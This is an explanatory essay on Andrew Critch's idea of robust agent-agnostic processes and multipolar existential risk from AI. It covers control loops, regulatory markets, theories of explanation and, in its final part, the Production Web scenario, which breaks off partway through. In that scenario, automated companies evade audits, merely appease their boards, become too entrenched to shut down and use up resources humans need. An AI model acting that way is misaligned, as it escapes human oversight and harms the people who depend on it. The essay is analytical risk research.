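# Robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs) and existential risk

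## What a robust agent-agnostic process is

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process among several agents that tends towards the same outcome whichever of them carry out its steps. An agent here is anything that makes choices and acts on them, such as a person, company, government or AI system. AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term on 31 March 2021 in a LessWrong post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert. Critch wanted a name for forces like competitive pressure, which no participant controls, which most participants may dislike, and which in his view could end humanity without any one person, company or machine being the cause.

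Critch was writing for people who already study existential risk from AI, and he took their vocabulary for granted. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. "Permanent" is the demanding word. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a horror without being existential in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the two ideas apart with a line of probability. Let $C$ stand for a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and $E$ for the event that humanity reaches a permanent existential endpoint. Then

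$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

where $C^c$ means that the catastrophe does not happen. The last term is easy to forget. It covers endings without any sudden disaster, such as a gradual and irreversible loss of human influence, and a good part of the worry about RAAPs belongs there.

A scenario is unipolar if one actor comes to dominate the world and multipolar if several powerful actors remain. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the danger does not require a single AI system in charge, as people sometimes assume. It compares the situation to that of chimpanzees, who are powerless even though no single human rules the world. "Take-off" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call it slow if institutions have years to react and fast if the change outruns them. Critch's stories are all multipolar,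 some with slow take-offs and some with fast ones, but he asks readers not to focus on speed because he thinks RAAPs can arise however quickly the agents inside them act. Intent alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its user or owner wants. It describes one system and the people it works for, so it does not determine how several such systems, each loyal to a different owner, will interact.

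### A walk to a restaurant

Critch illustrates RAAPs with an example that involves no AI, a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them and he wanders off, the others keep going, and after a while he takes steps to catch up. The order of the walkers also keeps changing. Whoever is at the front does more to choose the path, and whoever is at the back mostly follows. The process is agent-agnostic because the walk goes on much the same no matter who fills the roles of leader and follower.

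A RAAP must be both robust and agent-agnostic, and a process can have one property without the other. Suppose a tour guide leads the group and rounds up anyone who strays. The walk is robust to the distraction of any tourist, but it is not agent-agnostic because it depends entirely on the guide. A rumour passed along a single line of people is agent-agnostic, since anybody could occupy any place in the line, but it is not robust, since one person can stop it by refusing to pass it on.

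Gilbert, commenting on LessWrong as tkgilbert, explained "agent-agnostic" a little differently from Critch, as describing settings where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. On his view, someone trying to understand a failure in a market should ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in and whether unions exist before asking what a particular firm may do. Critch defines the term by what would happen if other agents carried out the steps, whereas Gilbert defines it by which explanation is better. The two definitions will usually agree, but only Critch's suggests an experiment, which is to replace the agents and see whether the outcome changes.

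Neither version has a precise boundary. Critch writes that the process is "not particularly sensitive" to who does what, but he gives no threshold. If every walker were replaced with someone who had just eaten, there would be no walk to the restaurant. Anyone who calls something a RAAP therefore needs to say which outcome is supposed to persist, which replacements it is supposed to survive, and how large a disturbance it is supposed to withstand.

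Critch observes that redirecting the whole group is sometimes easier than stopping one member, particularly when the group's plan is a "fragile consensus" that a new suggestion can easily reshape. Suppose you want to keep one member, Ben, away from the restaurant. If you work on Ben alone, his friends will wait for him, call him and ask what is wrong, and he will feel that he is missing dinner, so you have to keep working against that pull for as long as the walk lasts. If you instead convince the whole group that a different place has better food, they will all turn, and the same pull will bring Ben along.

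He suggests that, with AI, aligning or shutting down a particular system or company may fail to avert a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society as a whole. He is right to hedge, because an economy is harder to redirect than the group in the example with Ben. That example works because the pull on each individual is strong while the shared plan is weak, and because six people can all hear one person speak. Participants in an economy have contracts, debts and sunk investments, and nobody can suggest a new plan to all of them at once. The comparison still shows that if a process pulls members who stray back into line, an intervention on one of them has to keep overcoming that pull.

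### Control loops

According to Critch, a robust process probably contains a control loop, a feedback that pulls the process back on course after a disturbance. The standard example is a thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. The walkers do something similar without a device. Each of them notices how far away the others are, dislikes being left behind and adjusts his pace, so the group can stay together without anyone in charge.

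Critch wondered in passing whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust", and the suggestion has some merit. Engineers often use "reliability" for avoiding failure and "resilience" for recovering from it; *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. A boulder stays where it is because hardly anything can move it, whereas the walking group is easy to disturb but recovers. The processes Critch has in mind are more like the group, so an observer learns little from a successful disturbance and more from what happens in the following weeks or years.

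Critch's main example of a control loop on the scale of a society is competitive pressure, the loss of money, power or security that an agent suffers if it does not match its rivals. If one firm adopts a faster way of working, a rival that declines to follow loses customers. The rival may then copy the faster method, or it may shrink and leave its customers to firms that did, and either way the industry ends up faster. Critch describes a "race to the bottom" on safety among AI companies in the same terms, saying that a company that tries to hold on to its standards falls behind.

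This loop is harder to fight than the one in the restaurant example because firms can be replaced. The walkers stay together because anyone who strays comes back. If a firm strays, another can take its place, so the market doesn't need it to return. A competitive process therefore depends little on which firms take part, and a particular firm's good intentions can be sincere and still have little effect on the result.

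Looking for control loops is useful because it lets people make predictions without knowing the exact sequence of events. Someone who knows that an industry rewards speed can expect it to automate whatever slows it down, without knowing which jobs will go first or which company will act. Critch's Production Web, a scenario in which automated companies trade with each other until people no longer control the economy, rests on this kind of prediction. How reliable the prediction is depends on how strong the loop is. A pressure that takes two centuries to change anything, or that a modest tax would cancel, is still a control loop but would be a poor reason for alarm. Critch's definition doesn't cover strength, so anyone who uses it in an argument has to specify how strong the loop is.

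### Mechanisms and fields

Critch sketches the causes of control loops in a single sentence, saying that mechanisms cause fields and fields cause RAAPs. He takes "mechanism" from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules will lead self-interested participants to a desired result. He takes "field" from sociology, where it roughly means a social arena in which the surrounding structure, rather than free choice or chance, explains how people behave and what they want.

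In a public tender, for example, the mechanism could be a city's rule that the lowest bid wins every road contract. Construction firms begin to watch each other's costs, managers who can cut costs win promotion, and those with other priorities leave for other trades. This creates the field, an arena in which a newcomer's behaviour is easy to guess from the arena alone. The RAAP is the process that follows, in which bids fall and the asphalt gets thinner year after year, whichever firms are bidding. If residents object to the asphalt, they can criticise the current winner or change the rule so that durability counts.

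Critch likewise concludes that, for AI, avoiding unsafe RAAPs and ensuring that safe ones arise is a problem of mechanism design. The road example favors this conclusion because a single city council controls the rule. No such body wrote the rules under which states compete for military advantage, and some of what draws agents into a contest (scarcity, distrust, geography) is not a rule. His one sentence suggests where to look for causes, but he does not work through a case that shows how each causal link contributes.

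### Harmless and protective processes

A RAAP is not bad by definition. The walk to dinner is harmless, and other RAAPs are merely pointless. For example, *Organizing for Reliability* retells an army story in which an officer inspecting a gun drill asked what one man's part in it was for. Nobody knew until a veteran of the First World War recognised that the man was holding the horses. The horses and the gunners who had needed to hold them were long gone, but each generation of gunners had taught the step to the next.

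Some RAAPs protect people, and Critch points to a proposal that would deliberately create one. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose that governments license private regulators, which compete to sell oversight to AI companies. The government sets the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves the methods to the regulators. Every company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but may switch to another. The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because each keeps its licence only if it shows that it achieves the government's outcomes.

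This design has both parts of Critch's definition. It is intentionally agent-agnostic, because Clark and Hadfield write that Google and Microsoft's Bing might have different regulators, but both regulators would hold their clients to the same outcomes. The control loop works through audits, in which the government measures results. A regulator that falls short faces new conditions on its licence, suspension or revocation, after which its clients move to a competitor.

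Clark and Hadfield describe how the loop can fail. If only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, there is too little business to support several competing regulators. Regulators may also collude or help their clients cheat. Safety would then depend on whether the government is able and willing to withdraw licences, though it would have only five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies. In *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model with one government, a population of regulators and a population of AI companies, the gain in safety likewise depends on the incentives that reward regulators for vigilance.

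California has since set up part of such a scheme. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a register of AI auditors and a higher, state-credentialed tier of "independent verification organizations". But as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, no developer has to commission an audit. One that does may gain some protection in court. Clark and Hadfield's loop depends on compulsory audits, whereas a developer that skips California's audit stays in the market. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers give them a reason to be lenient, and this objection would apply even if audits were compulsory. In that case competition among verifiers would become a race to the bottom, and the protective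 process would become a harmful one with the same structure.

Critch's other protective example is the high-reliability organisation, which runs very hazardous technology at high capacity with very few accidents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises the argument of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who predicted catastrophic failure in hazardous systems whose parts interact in complex and tightly coupled ways, because trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next. (Critch thinks that building tightly coupled systems is itself a RAAP, because people often patch the problems of one tight coupling by adding another.) Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) recounts how Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical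 grid to learn how the people there manage to avoid accidents despite such risks.

The carriers show the agent-agnostic side best. According to Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), flight operations on a large carrier are so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, can know every task that safe flying requires. No single officer, however competent, can therefore keep the operation safe. The crew divides the work into small units, and sailors come and go. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists features that high-reliability organisations tend to share, including redundancy, constant training and decisions made close to the problem. These features let a newcomer step into a role and let colleagues catch a mistake before it spreads.

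Dietterich concludes that people who use AI in high-risk settings must make the combination of humans and machine work in this way, and Critch agrees. This hope is reasonable, but *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies looked at parts of organisations, such as the flight deck, which need not represent the whole. Unlike a navy, an AI company might also lose customers to a rival that trains its staff less, so a protective process inside the company would have to withstand the competitive process outside it.

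### Two claims that need different evidence

Critch ends his post by claiming that RAAPs can emerge wherever many agents interact, and that at least a few of them could threaten humanity's existence as AI improves. Readers who accept the first claim can easily accept the second too, because they still have in mind the examples that make the first so plausible.

Observing an outcome that persisted while the participants changed can support the claim that such processes exist, as can an experiment that changes the participants. The cases can be small and need not involve AI. The restaurant and flight deck examples already provide most of the support needed. Critch regards wars and economies as relatively obvious examples, and few people would dispute the general idea.

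They do not support the existential claim. That claim requires a particular process to lead to a permanent endpoint, and to continue after people see where it leads and have every reason to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly asks why safeguards, and the remaining chances of survival or restoration, would be insufficient. Humanity has not gone extinct before, so there are no past cases to answer from. The available evidence is indirect and consists of scenarios, arguments about incentives, formal models, small-scale experiments, and historical processes that did great harm or that people managed to halt.

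Evidence that AI systems can do damage together that none would do alone is relevant to RAAPs, but it does not by itself show that one exists. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that minor faults, tolerable in one system, may compound across many in ways that inspecting any single system would miss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise distinguishes risks that cannot be traced to one agent. Such harm might come from a RAAP, but it might also come from an unlucky combination of particular systems and disappear as soon as someone replaced two of them.

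## How such a process differs from the action of an agent

Suppose that companies automate one job after another until people lose control of the economy and eventually cannot survive in it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch gives two explanations of such a catastrophe. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people from controlling the world, and eventually from existing.

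Critch considers the explanations complementary, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body without contradicting each other. Someone who focuses on the agents will try to give all of them a strong aversion to marginalising or killing people, while someone who focuses on the pressure will try to lower it to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary. He admits that people still need to work out what level of pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what evidence would convince those in it that a new arrangement is more cooperative.

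The comparison with chemistry and biology does not fully hold, because the two explanations can lead to different conclusions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose five particular companies had behaved well. Humanity might have survived, in which case competitive pressure alone was not enough to destroy it, or other companies might have taken their place with the same result. Reviewers of the post on LessWrong disagreed about how much of the danger comes from actors who would be replaced in this way. One reviewer, who had every person they mentored study the post, valued it for showing that the risk "is not about agency". Another replied that the biggest problems do concern agency and that the post distracts people from them.

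### Why Critch does not call the process an agent

Critch offers an informal definition for readers who would like to think of RAAPs as agents. Suppose an agent $A$ runs on several "host agents" $A_1, \dots, A_n$. Then $A$ is a RAAP if

- its Cartesian boundary cuts across the Cartesian boundaries of the hosts, and
- it tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with the part of it that runs on one of the hosts.

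A Cartesian boundary is the line between an agent and its environment, across which information comes in and actions go out. A person's boundary is roughly the skin. The boundary of a feud between two families runs through people instead of around them, because the feud takes up only part of each relative's mind. If one cousin makes peace, the others carry on the feud. A feud therefore resembles what Critch describes, but he applies the two conditions to something that is already an agent, and meeting them would not make a feud an agent.

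Critch recommends against thinking of such a process as an agent because he expects this to cause more confusion than it is worth. He doesn't say what the confusion would be, but someone who pictures competitive pressure as an agent may start to wonder what it wants, or look for somebody to negotiate with. Critch would rather people looked for control loops outside the usual characters in stories about the future.

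The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use "group agent" for a group that itself has beliefs and aims and acts on them, as a company or a court arguably does. Unlike a market, a company can sign a contract, revise its plans when it learns something new and answer for what it has done. But the categories overlap in practice, because a company may keep the same purchasing policy for decades while its entire staff turns over. The policy is then a RAAP among the employees, while the company is an agent among other companies. Anyone who claims that an outcome would survive a change of agents therefore has to specify whether the agents are employees or companies.

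### Explaining an outcome without saying who caused it

The agent-agnostic explanation can be useful even though it leaves out nearly every event on the way to the catastrophe. Philosophers have long argued about explanations of this kind. In a well-known example from Alan Garfinkel, a fox eats a rabbit. One could say this happened because the rabbit passed within reach of that fox, or because there were a lot of foxes. The second explanation is more useful to someone who wants to keep rabbits alive, because if the rabbit had turned left and escaped that fox, another would probably have caught it.

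Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, discusses another of Garfinkel's examples. A teacher decides in advance that a class of fifty will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and she did write a thoughtful and original exam, but that is not enough to explain her grade. She also had to write the best exam in the class. If the teacher had graded each student separately, there would have been $3^{50}$ possible sets of grades, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. The curve leaves

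$$\frac{50!}{1!\,24!\,25!} \approx 3 \times 10^{15}$$

The grading curve rules out all but about one in 230 million of the possibilities, yet any of the fifty students could still get the A. It explains very well why there was only one A, but hardly explains why Mary got it. Similarly, competitive pressure might explain why some company released an unsafe product without explaining why this particular company did, so both of Critch's explanations can be true at once.

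Haslanger distinguishes a position in a structure, which she calls a node, from whoever occupies it. She compares the occupant to a dog treat inside a ball that rolls down a hill into a gully. The treat would have ended up there whether it was bacon or beef, and even if the wind had been stronger or the slope gentler. The shape of the ball matters, because a treat inside a cube would probably have stayed on the hill. Haslanger calls explanations in terms of nodes more stable because they remain correct when minor details change.

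Gilbert's view that roles explain major decisions better than particular agents do is a structural explanation in this sense. He adds (as tkgilbert) that these decisions lead to path-dependent behaviour, in which early events constrain later ones. For example, drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road because of choices people made long ago. Either side would have worked, but now almost any driver will conform. An outcome can therefore depend on how a process began even if it no longer depends on who takes part.

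Gilbert also concludes that particular forms of market failure are the most likely path to a multipolar catastrophe, and that addressing them might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms. This could conflict with Critch's wish to reduce competitive pressure, because breaking up a dominant firm may leave several rivals that compete harder. Antitrust enforcement would help if the danger came from one firm's market power, but it could make things worse if the danger came from competition.

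### Equilibria and points of no return

Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) deals with systems that reach the same state from many different starting points. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been sitting in an office for hours, which we can explain without knowing how hot it was at first.

Sober's own example comes from population genetics, as Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, explains. A population has two traits, A and B, and natural selection favours whichever is rarer. To see how this works, let $p$ be the share of the population with trait A, and suppose that offspring inherit their parent's trait. Suppose also, with numbers made up for illustration, that an individual with A has $3 - 2p$ offspring on average and one with B has $1 + 2p$. The share with A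 in the next generation is then

$$p' = \frac{p(3-2p)}{p(3-2p) + (1-p)(1+2p)}$$

If 30% of the population has A, the share rises to 39% in the next generation and 44% in the one after. If 80% has A, the share falls to 68% and then 60%. Either way it approaches 50%, so a biologist who finds the share near 50% can explain why without knowing where it started.

The two exceptions are the complete loss of A and the complete loss of B, because selection cannot bring either back. Sober calls a state that a process cannot leave an absorbing state, and human extinction is one. The existential claim about RAAPs therefore requires the process to recover from disturbances for as long as it runs, and then to end in a state from which humanity cannot recover.

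Sober also distinguishes a global equilibrium, which a system reaches from any starting point, from a local one, which it reaches only from some. The difference is a matter of degree, and the same is true for RAAPs. The claim that every industrial society will automate people out of power is much stronger than the same claim about only those societies with weak unions and no effective regulator, although someone could use the same label for both.

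Sober argues that an equilibrium explanation is not causal, because it does not identify what actually brought the system to its final state. Pendergraft replies that it still gives causal information, since it describes the forces that constrain the system. Pendergraft's position suits RAAPs better. Critch's claim that no single agent causes the catastrophe still allows for other causes, and anyone who hopes to prevent the catastrophe needs to know which forces to change.

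Frank Jackson and Pettit's *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992) gives another defence of explanations that leave out detail. It challenges the assumption, which Jackson and Pettit find in the work of the social theorist Jon Elster, that an explanation is better simply for being closer to the details of how something came about. What they call a "program explanation" cites a condition which ensures that something or other will produce the effect. The usual illustration is a sealed flask of water that cracks when the water boils. Some particular molecule hit the glass at the crucial point, but once the water was boiling, one of them was almost certain to do so. Similarly, a particular manager decides to automate a factory, but strong enough competitive pressure ensures that some manager will.

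That comparison assumes that competition produces its effects as reliably as boiling water does. Physicists can show why boiling makes a crack so likely, but someone who cites competitive pressure may not have shown why it makes an outcome likely. *Program explanation and higher-order properties* (Bliss and Fernandez, 2010) also argues that program explanation accounts for only a limited range of explanations in the special sciences (those other than fundamental physics). Even if some explanations at that level are good, it doesn't follow that an appeal to a social force is one of them.

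### Elster's objection

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster criticises Marxist writers for assuming that every institution in a capitalist society serves capitalism and persists because it does. He accuses them of protecting this assumption by changing the time horizon. If a government acts against capitalists' interests today, the theorist can say it is serving their long-term interests, so nothing counts as evidence against the theory. Elster pressed the point in a debate with the philosopher G. A. Cohen that includes *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982). He thinks that explaining a pattern by its effects requires identifying the feedback mechanism by which those effects sustain the pattern.

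A RAAP need not benefit anyone, so Critch's explanations are not functional in the strict sense. Elster faults the Marxists for forgetting that societies can generate patterns that destroy them, which is very close to Critch's worry. But explaining a pattern by a control loop also means explaining it by its effects, which makes it easy to assume a mechanism without evidence, as with functional explanations. For example, someone can notice that automation keeps spreading and attribute it to competitive pressure without checking whether firms that resist actually suffer.

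People can use prices, market shares and bankruptcies to check whether an ordinary firm that declines to automate loses customers to its rivals. This competitive pressure is not always strong. One LessWrong reviewer objected that almost all of Critch's scenarios assume that much of the economy makes whatever change is most efficient, although big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against a change.

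The case is weaker for governments. In one of Critch's scenarios, some countries use loose rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries then loosen theirs or decline in importance. This is plausible for a small country that depends on foreign investment. But a state that loses some business does not close down as a firm does, and a country with many customers can require companies that sell there to follow its rules.

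The last stage of the scenario involves no obvious feedback. Critch supposes that by the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The process would then be hard to stop because it is entrenched, not because something restores it after an interruption. Even if economists proved that the competitive loop exists, they would have explained how automation spreads but not why people could no longer reverse it.

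Elster's demand is also hard to meet for a loop that has not yet operated. In a young industry, perhaps no firm has tried to slow down, so no rival has had a chance to take its customers. Jackson and Pettit's work includes what Mäki (2003), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2*, calls "resilience explanation". This roughly means explaining why a pattern would survive a disturbance, rather than how it arose. Such an explanation can be correct before any disturbance happens, but testing it requires disturbing the process or finding a case in which something else did.

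### Three checks and a town with six bakeries

Critch gives no procedure for deciding whether something is a RAAP. One can derive three checks from his definition, though they are an interpretation of it and he does not propose them himself:

- **Swap the agents.** Put different agents in the same roles and see whether the outcome changes. "Swap test" is a convenient name for this.
- **Remove one agent.** Take it out without a replacement and see whether the process continues.
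- **Disturb one agent, or several.** Push them off course for a while and see whether the process recovers.

Imagine a town with six bakeries that all close on Sundays. One of them starts to open, and within a year they are all open. Suppose that a bakery which stays closed while its rivals are open loses £500 a week in profit to them, and that opening on Sunday costs £200 in wages. If $v$ is the value in pounds that an owner places on a free Sunday, she will open when

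$$500 > 200 + v$$

which means when $v$ is below 300. All six owners would prefer that everybody closed, since customers would buy their bread on Saturday, and the owners would save the wages and have the day off.

The swap test replaces six owners who value a free Sunday at £50 with six who value it at £250, since new owners with the same tastes as the old ones would test very little. If the bakeries still open, the outcome has passed a fairly demanding test. They would not open under six devout owners who value their Sundays at £1,000, so the label can apply only to owners below the £300 threshold.

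A single devout owner among five ordinary ones would close on Sundays and lose £500 a week. If her bakery made a weekly profit of £900 before the others began to open on Sundays, she still makes £400 and can carry on indefinitely. If it made £400, she is now losing £100 a week and will have to sell, probably to someone who opens on Sundays. Her convictions are equally strong in both cases, but her earlier profits determine whether the market eventually replaces her.

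If the bakery that first opened on Sundays became a shoe shop, the other five should stay open on Sundays, because they would still compete for one another's customers. If they all closed on Sundays instead, Sunday opening probably depended on one aggressive owner. A process can depend on how many agents fill a role even if it does not depend on which ones do. In a town with only two bakeries, removing one leaves a monopolist who can close on Sundays and sell the same bread on Saturday.

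Suppose a burst water main disturbs the process by closing all six bakeries every Sunday for a month. If they are open on Sundays again a few weeks after the repair, something is making them return to Sunday opening. If the owners find they like the day off and stay closed, Sunday opening was closer to a habit.

The bakeries could pass all these checks without any competitive pressure. Perhaps most people in the town work on Saturdays, and even a monopolist would open on Sunday to serve them. The council could find out more by ordering all six to close on Sundays. If competition is the reason they open, the owners should be pleased, because none of them will lose customers to the others. If demand is the reason, they will lose sales and complain. Elster wanted this sort of evidence, which bears on the mechanism as well as the pattern.

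Elster's complaint about time horizons is also a good reason to say in advance what would show that a process is not a RAAP. For example, someone might predict that if a town has at least three bakeries and the owners value a free Sunday at less than £300, most of the bakeries will be open on Sundays again within six months of any interruption. Suppose that new owners who value a free Sunday at less than £300 then close on Sundays for two years while their rivals open, and keep their customers. The prediction would be wrong, and so would the claim that competition makes Sunday opening a RAAP in that town. Replying that competition would eventually force the bakeries to open would repeat the manoeuvre that Elster described.

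Critch varies whether companies automate managers or engineers first, and whether banks fall behind or automate themselves, and his scenarios end the same way each time. These variations illustrate what he means by "agent-agnostic", but they are not evidence that a real economy would behave the same way, because he chose the endings.

### Structural risk, Moloch and inadequate equilibria

Critch credits several earlier writers with similar ideas, including the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structural risk" for risk that comes from the relations and incentives between actors, as distinct from accident or misuse. Critch applies the idea to two countries that threaten each other with annihilation and rely on automated systems to detect an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war. The malfunction is an accident, but it would not have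 killed everyone if the countries had trusted each other more or had some way to de-escalate. Critch concludes that the same event can be both a harmful accident and a harmful RAAP, and that better detectors and less hostile relations would each make it less likely.

Structural risk is the broader idea because it does not require a control loop. For example, two states might accidentally enter a dangerous confrontation that ends within a week and never recurs. Critch finds Zwetsloot and Dafoe's perspective fairly agent-agnostic but says they pay little attention to the loops that make such situations persist.

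In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everybody hates, and answers "Moloch", the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Several of Critch's peers thought of Moloch when he described the Production Web. The name conveys how it feels to be caught in such a system, but it encourages people to imagine an agent, which Critch wants to avoid. It also doesn't identify a mechanism, so the bakers could blame Moloch for their lost Sundays without noticing the £500. And the participants in a RAAP don't have to hate it, since Critch's walkers, for example, presumably want their dinner.

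*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about bad situations that nobody can fix alone. Critch reads it as an account of how societies get stuck with bad RAAPs, where "stuck" means robust to attempts to get unstuck. The bakeries are stuck once they all open on Sundays. But an equilibrium can stay the same for a century, whereas a RAAP may keep changing. If the bakers also opened a little earlier every year until none of them slept, the process would keep getting worse. Critch's existential worry is about processes of this kind.

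### Whether a few powerful groups create most of the risk

Other researchers think a small number of identifiable groups produce most global risk, so it is a mistake to look for its source in impersonal forces. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, has argued that only very large actors, such as military-industrial complexes, the fossil fuel industry and big technology companies, have the resources to endanger humanity. The United States and Russia own almost 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, and an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Only a few companies can afford to build the most powerful AI models. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson reached a related conclusion with a simple model of biological attacks. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of difficult steps, and powerful groups are so much better at this that they account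 for more of the risk than weak ones, despite being far fewer.

These facts show who has dangerous capabilities, but not whether other people in the same positions would act differently. A role with only two occupants can still be agent-agnostic. Mutual nuclear deterrence between Washington and Moscow has survived many changes of leader, and a change of political system in Moscow, although both arsenals have shrunk a great deal since the 1980s. But David Althaus and Tobias Baumann point to dictators such as Hitler and Stalin, whose malevolence contributed to some of the worst atrocities in history. A different leader might well have changed the outcome in those cases, and keeping malevolent people out of power would be a sensible precaution.

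Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, give a formula that leaves room for powerful groups and for weaknesses in society as a whole:

$$\text{Existential risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Exposure}$$

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the contact between them. A few groups might create most of the hazards, while vulnerabilities such as weak institutions or distrust of authorities belong to whole societies. Taken literally, the formula implies that halving any one factor would halve the risk. All three would be hard to measure, so the formula is more useful as a reminder that there are other ways to reduce risk besides controlling a few dangerous groups.

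The two views also differ over responsibility. If a few groups create most of the risk, they deserve most of the blame, and regulators should concentrate on them. If a RAAP creates it, responsibility extends to the people who could change the rules, and perhaps to the investors and customers who reward the fastest company. An executive may use this as an excuse, saying that if her company didn't build a dangerous system, somebody else would. She is claiming that the outcome would pass the swap test, so she should be able to say which rival would build the system and how soon.

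Even if she is right, that doesn't show she is blameless, just as a getaway driver isn't blameless merely because the gang could easily have replaced him. If there are only a few companies, each also has more opportunity to do something about the pressure it complains of. Six bakers can meet and agree to close on Sundays, which six thousand could not do, though competition law may forbid some such agreements unless a government makes or approves them.

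## The scenarios and the pressures that drive them

Critch argues for the existential claim mainly through stories, since there is no past human extinction to cite. The longest story, the Production Web, appears in four versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. *TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells it with a different ending.

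### The Production Web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistants", software that analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon discover that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including chief executives, and companies that leave decisions to people fall behind.

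The automated companies then begin trading with each other. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities can close deals very quickly. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything, given materials, electricity and a site. Eventually the group needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software, and within a few years software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with generous retirement packages.

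Up to this point most people are better off. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to bring a legal case against the companies. American antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard, which roughly asks whether consumers are worse off, for instance by paying more. Regulators can't learn much from audits, because the companies have replaced banks with faster digital currencies and left no paper trail. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies threaten human survival, nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

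Companies can go on producing without human customers by selling to each other. Critch and Russell compare this to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and whatever is in the water, and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. They compare people who depend on the companies to ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and have to protect the trees.

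In Critch's 2021 version, each company loosely aims to maximise production in its sector. In the 2023 version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which they learned by imitating human executives. This is easier to believe because nobody has to give a company the strange goal of maximising production. The ending is also less certain. Humanity might shut the companies down and endure decades of hardship and possibly famine, fight a war against them, or die out before organising a defence. If people shut the companies down and later recovered, the outcome would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

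Critch and Russell also divide the competitive pressure into two parts. A company gains from automating its own work and from dealing with other automated companies, which respond faster. The second part makes the pressure grow as automation spreads. A builder who takes two days to answer an email loses little business while his rivals take just as long, but he loses a lot once they answer in a second.

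### What the four versions change

| Version | Where automation starts | Money | Governments | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management, then engineering | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | Cannot follow the companies' dealings | Years |
| 1b | Engineering, then management | As in 1a | As in 1a | Years |
| 1c | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep up | Demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract companies | Years |
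| 1d | Deal-making by autonomous organisations | A new digital currency from the start | Move slowly because the organisations seem beneficial | Days to months, with the crisis in year two |

In every version, automated companies or organisations outpace human institutions and trade with each other, people realise the danger too late, and the resources humans need run out.

Version 1d is about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software and make agreements that the software carries out automatically. A fictional company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Five DAOs exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They get some of these deals by running anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, which makes the companies readier to bargain. One rich DAO builds free houses, 100,000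 a day by the end of the first year, and nearly everybody is delighted. In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, the number of factories would multiply by six every day, and after ten days a single factory would have become

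$$6^{10} \approx 60 \text{ million}$$

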